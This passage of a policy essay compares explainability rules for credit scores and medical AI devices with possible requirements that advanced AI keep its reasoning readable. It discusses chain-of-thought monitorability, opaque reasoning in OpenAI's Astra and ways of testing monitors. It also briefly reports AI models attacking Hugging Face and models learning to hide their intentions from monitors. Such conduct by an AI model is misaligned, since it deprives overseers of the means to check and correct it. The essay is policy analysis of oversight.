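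Validation before sale also doesn't show how well a device will work after a hospital buys a new scanner or the developer updates the model. Since 2022, US law has let developers describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests those changes must pass, instead of making a new submission for each change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance for AI devices. The Congressional Research Service reports that in late 2025 the FDA was still gathering views on how to monitor devices after sale, and that Congress has asked the agency whether it needs new powers to do so.

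### How much validation the public can see

If test results are to replace explanations, outsiders need to see the results. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 FDA-authorised devices. Developers had tested 126 of the devices only on past records, and 93 summaries did not report testing at more than one site. IntuitionLabs cites a later review of 691 devices, in which 1.6% of the summaries mentioned a randomised trial, fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes, and 5.8% of the devices had been recalled.

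Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, also searched trial registers and medical journals. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial. Only the three in the title had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

These figures overstate the lack of testing. The FDA says its public summaries leave out most of what a developer may submit, so its reviewers may have seen far more. Many of the devices also do modest jobs, such as measuring an organ, for which a survival trial would make little sense. But a hospital checking whether a device will work on its own patients has only the public material. IDx-DR is an exception, with a published protocol, locked software and an independent reading centre. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its manufacturer also accepts contractual liability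 for the system's diagnoses, which gives clinics some protection that a heat map could not.

### European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, must check such software before it is sold. The manufacturer has to provide a clinical evaluation, but the regulation does not require that anyone be able to read the model. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a 2026 study from a German diabetes centre, notes that IDx-DR is sold in Europe as a class IIa device. The European version sorts patients into four grades of disease instead of two.

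European buyers have had even less official information than American buyers, because notified bodies do not publish their assessments. Published research has partly made up for this. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 radiology AI products on the European market, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020.

The AI Act adds a duty closer to explainability. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if a notified body must assess them, which covers nearly all diagnostic imaging software. The manufacturer must make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must design it so that people can oversee it. The Act does not expressly require an interpretable model, and a manufacturer could probably argue that clear instructions, known error rates and a marked image are enough. Patients get less than borrowers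 because the Act's right to an explanation covers a list of uses that includes credit scoring but not medical devices as such. A patient screened by an autonomous device with no human involved might be able to rely on the GDPR instead, though the leading cases are about credit.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 agreement that postponed the rules for credit scoring also moved the start date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission had proposed going further and moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

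## How far the precedents carry over to requiring human-readable AI

The rules for credit scores and medical devices apply to products that do one job. An advanced AI system may do thousands, and a law requiring it to be "human-readable" could mean several things. Suppose a city asks such a system which of its 40 bridges to repair first, and Hana, an engineer, has to approve the answer.

The law might require an output that Hana can check, such as a ranking with the inspection records and load calculations that support it. She could then confirm the ranking without knowing how the system found it. A stricter law might require written reasoning that reflects the computation. If the system ranked a bridge first because of rust on its cables, the steps it wrote while working out the ranking would have to mention the rust. The strictest law would require internal representations tied to human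 concepts, so that a specialist could find the part of the network that represents rust and measure its effect on the ranking.

A scorecard meets all three requirements because its points are both the calculation and the explanation. A large language model may meet one and fail the others. For example, it can write a correct proof that has little to do with how it found the result, or it can reason in plain English even though nobody understands the network that produces the words.

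### Existing and proposed requirements

No American or European law appears to impose any of these requirements on advanced AI systems in general. The closest text is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must reduce a model's systemic risks to an acceptable level before proceeding with it. One measure they can choose is "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", as the Dutch non-profit ALLAI's summary, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), puts it. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Other options include filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers who prefer not to follow the code can show compliance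 in other ways.

The code is firmer about reporting. A 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the code has developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

American proposals concentrate on testing and internal controls. In September 2026 senators were debating a bill that would make AI companies show they were taking "reasonable precautions" against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies then asked the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and independent evaluations, but not for readable reasoning. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make developers describe their training data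 and models' known limitations, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy.

Six large companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that month, centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

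Colorado's legislators have considered a bill from May that would drop a requirement that companies explain how their technology works, according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026). People could still check the data behind an important decision, appeal the decision and ask for a human to review it. This would be roughly like keeping the right under American credit law to see a credit report, but losing the right to be told why credit was refused.

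Companies' commitments to readable reasoning have been vague. After reports that OpenAI's Astra model did some of its reasoning outside text, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "we care deeply" about monitoring chains of thought (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the reported design might violate "one of the few redlines" in the industry. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, it reported in its documentation "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Pachocki's statement set no minimum level of monitorability, so it is hard to say whether the release was consistent with it.

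Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers publish five indicators: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, how easily a person can follow the reasoning, how faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported all five, although each indicator had been reported by at least one of them. Under the proposal, developers would have to report a decline in readability but could still release the model.

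### What readable reasoning costs

Kirchner and colleagues, who credit the phrase "legibility tax" to Jan Leike (2022), showed this tax with grade-school maths problems. When they trained a large model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and worse at judging whether its working was correct. They then trained it against a verifier, a language model about a thousandth of its size. The large model was trained to write both correct solutions that the verifier would accept and wrong ones that it would mistake for correct, and over several rounds the verifier learned to tell them apart. After this training, people could check the correct solutions as well as those the model had written before any training in the experiment. The model was much more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers.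 A verifier ten times smaller than this one made training unstable, and one as large as the model being trained left the solutions accurate but hard to read.

That experiment measured how much performance a model loses when people must be able to check its output. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid this trade-off by reasoning in whatever way works best, then writing a separate, clear proof of its answer. Hana might be satisfied with that proof, but it would not meet a law that required the reasoning itself to be readable.

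Later studies of written reasoning differ on how much accuracy is lost by keeping it readable. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained models partly on whether other models could carry out their reasoning. Training only for faithfulness raised the average legibility score by 1.5 points, while training only for correctness lowered it by 2.1. The combined method kept legibility at 94.1, close to the best result. These scores measure how much readability is lost when a developer ignores it, but not how much accuracy is lost by protecting it.

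*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between a model's ability and how easily its reasoning can be monitored. On maths problems, the two rose together in one small model and moved in opposite directions in another. One model trained only to follow instructions became highly monitorable but did substantially worse at its tasks. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), which proposes dividing a model into specialised modules, cites an estimate from earlier work that similar designs reduce performance by a few percentage points.

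The largest drawback of requiring human-readable AI may be giving up more efficient designs. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of work before it has to write something down and read it back. Astra reportedly gets around part of this limit by passing its internal state through some of its layers more than once. If each layer counts as one step, a 100-layer network that runs half its layers four times can take 250 steps between words instead of 100. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the technique improved performance, and Kahn writes that it can save considerable computing power. OpenAI does not appear to have published the size of either gain. Pachocki said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, so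 OpenAI may have given up some performance or efficiency even on this model.

A lender can train both a scorecard and a set of boosted trees in a few months and measure how much less accurate the scorecard is. Few AI developers would train a second leading model just to make this comparison, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

Keeping AI human-readable may also get harder as models improve. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. They expect their models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. A law that banned looped designs would therefore at most slow the decline in monitorability.

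### Concepts without names

Every input on a credit scorecard has a name before anyone builds the model, but a language model learns its own concepts, which may not match human words. A specialist helping Hana might find a part of the network that responds to rust, but also to old paint and to reports by one particular inspector. Labelling it "rust" would mislead her, just as a wrong reason code misleads a credit applicant. A requirement for readable internal representations is therefore much harder to meet than any explainability rule for lenders.

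Developers could respond by building readable parts into the model from the start. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) tried this on small language models with 125 million parameters, training their internal units to be clear detectors of particular patterns. When this pressure was too strong, some units became "perfectly crisp and completely uninformative", like a scorecard question that every applicant answers the same way. Adding a requirement that each unit vary fixed this, and recovered both legibility and the quality of the text predictions. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run per design on models far smaller than commercial ones. A clear detector may also detect a pattern that people have no word for.

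The difference matters less for written reasoning, which uses words people already understand. But *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a survey of reasons developers might or might not abandon text, lists the information lost in writing as one reason to abandon it. A developer that requires reasoning in words may lose some useful patterns that words can't express, much as a scorecard may miss patterns in raw bank statements.

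### Judgements without outcomes

A lender learns within a few years which borrowers defaulted, but Hana may wait 30 years to find out whether she repaired the wrong bridge, and if none collapses she will never know. A readability requirement is easier to justify for judgements like hers, because a regulator cannot rely on test results as it does for imaging devices, but it is also harder to calibrate, because nobody can measure how much it reduces accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues' training method also needs problems with known answers, which these judgements don't provide.

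Lending and medical records have similar gaps, since they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid or how asthmatic patients would have fared without intensive care. A regulator can also create cases with known outcomes by planting errors. Suppose testers insert one serious error into each of 100 bridge rankings. Engineers who see only the ranking catch 50 of the errors, and engineers who also read the system's reasoning catch 75. The extra 25 directly measure how much the reasoning helps, similar to the last of Davies and Bearman's indicators. This is a better measure than most explainability rules have had, though it could overstate the benefit because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

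### Competition across borders

A foreign lender competing with an American one for the same applicant has the same duty to give reasons, so the duty doesn't put the American lender at a disadvantage. International competition makes a national requirement harder to sustain for AI, because developers in several countries sell similar systems to the same customers. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable designs, but each fears that a rival will drop them and offer comparable performance more cheaply. Several experts told Kahn that this worried them more than Astra itself. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on a related problem, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to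 slow down alone.

A country can reduce this problem by applying the requirement to systems sold there. Europe's rules for medical devices bind foreign manufacturers that sell in Europe, and a rule on AI could do the same. But such a rule would not cover a system that a foreign developer used only internally. Developers also have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened, according to the policy specialist Peter Wildeford.

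Delaney and colleagues point out that how much coordination a requirement needs depends on the size of the tax. If the tax is small, voluntary agreements may be enough, but a large one might call for an international agreement that countries can verify. In the post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the three was "pretty undecided" about whether to push for such policies, because the size of the tax was unclear and the effort might backfire.

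### Rationales and recomputation

Anyone with SCHUFA's points table can confirm a score by adding up the 12 numbers, but Hana has no comparable way to confirm that a written rationale produced the ranking in front of her. This makes a requirement for faithful reasoning harder to enforce. Measuring readability alone won't solve the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether an unaided person can follow it and on whether it includes every necessary step. Neither grade measures whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer.

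The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that a model needs it on hard problems. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that models must write out long chains of reasoning because the network cannot complete them otherwise. The text would then be part of the calculation, and an outsider could test it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does something close to recomputing a score. It gives a weaker model part of the reasoning and checks whether that model can solve the problem, though the weaker model might reach the answer in a different way.

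This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that people find hard to follow from reasoning that omits what they need to know, and treats the omissions as the more urgent problem. It also reports that training models specifically for monitorability helped, including in models whose monitorability had already declined.

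A regulator could at least find out how much a model is *able* to leave out of its rationale. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a measure of how many sequential steps a model can take without putting anything into words. In the earlier example, looping half the layers raised it from 100 to 250. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests that outside evaluators could verify such figures without seeing the design, by interviewing employees, with a channel for whistleblowers. A high figure would show that the model could have done more of the work without writing it down, but would not prove that the rationale was false.

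### Three designs a legislator could copy

The simplest design to copy is the duty to give reasons. A law could require anyone who uses AI for an important decision to state the main factors behind it. Language models make this easy because they can write a fluent justification for almost anything, but the likely failure is a plausible reason that had little to do with the decision. American lenders still have no official test for catching such reasons, but an AI law could include one. For example, Hana could replace the report of rust with a clean inspection and run the system again. If it still ranked the bridge first, rust was probably not a main reason. This test would have the same weaknesses as the ones for refusal letters, such as missing important factors that the system left out of its explanation.

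A duty to use a recomputable model would let outsiders check much more. It suits decisions that people make repeatedly from the same kinds of inputs. The city could use an AI system to help design a points table for bridges, publish the table and let any engineer add up the points. FICO already builds some scorecards this way. But the unreadable part could move into the inputs, as with the external risk estimate in FICO's contest, so the law would have to specify where the inputs may come from.

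Such a duty would work badly for general-purpose systems. Rerunning the same network would give the same answer without explaining it, and requiring that people be able to redo every step by hand would exclude many of the tasks these systems are useful for. Legislators would probably exempt them, as American bank supervisors did when they left generative AI out of their model guidance, and the duty would then apply only to simpler systems.

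The third design follows the exemption for clinical software. Developers would face a demanding review by default but could avoid some of it by keeping their systems' reasoning readable. Each developer could then weigh the legibility tax, meaning what it would lose by keeping the reasoning readable, against the cost of review. Suppose a full review costs $25 million, including the delay. A developer with a legibility tax of $5 million will take the exemption, and one with a tax of $40 million will choose the review. Developers of the most capable systems would probably choose the review, so the regulator would still need good ways to test opaque models.

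The exemption also has value only if developers would otherwise have to undergo a review. Outside audits of American developers have so far been voluntary, so Congress would first have to create mandatory evaluations like those ARI asked for.

Even then, developers might qualify with documents that nobody reads, which is the main weakness of the medical version. A legislator could avoid this by making the exemption depend on a planted-fault test, with independent reviewers who have access to the raw reasoning. The developer would not qualify if the reviewers caught no more errors with the reasoning than without it. The regulator would also have to check how the developer had trained the model, because a developer trying to pass a readability test might be tempted to penalise the model for what it writes in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman warn that this can teach a model to hide its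 intentions without changing its behaviour.
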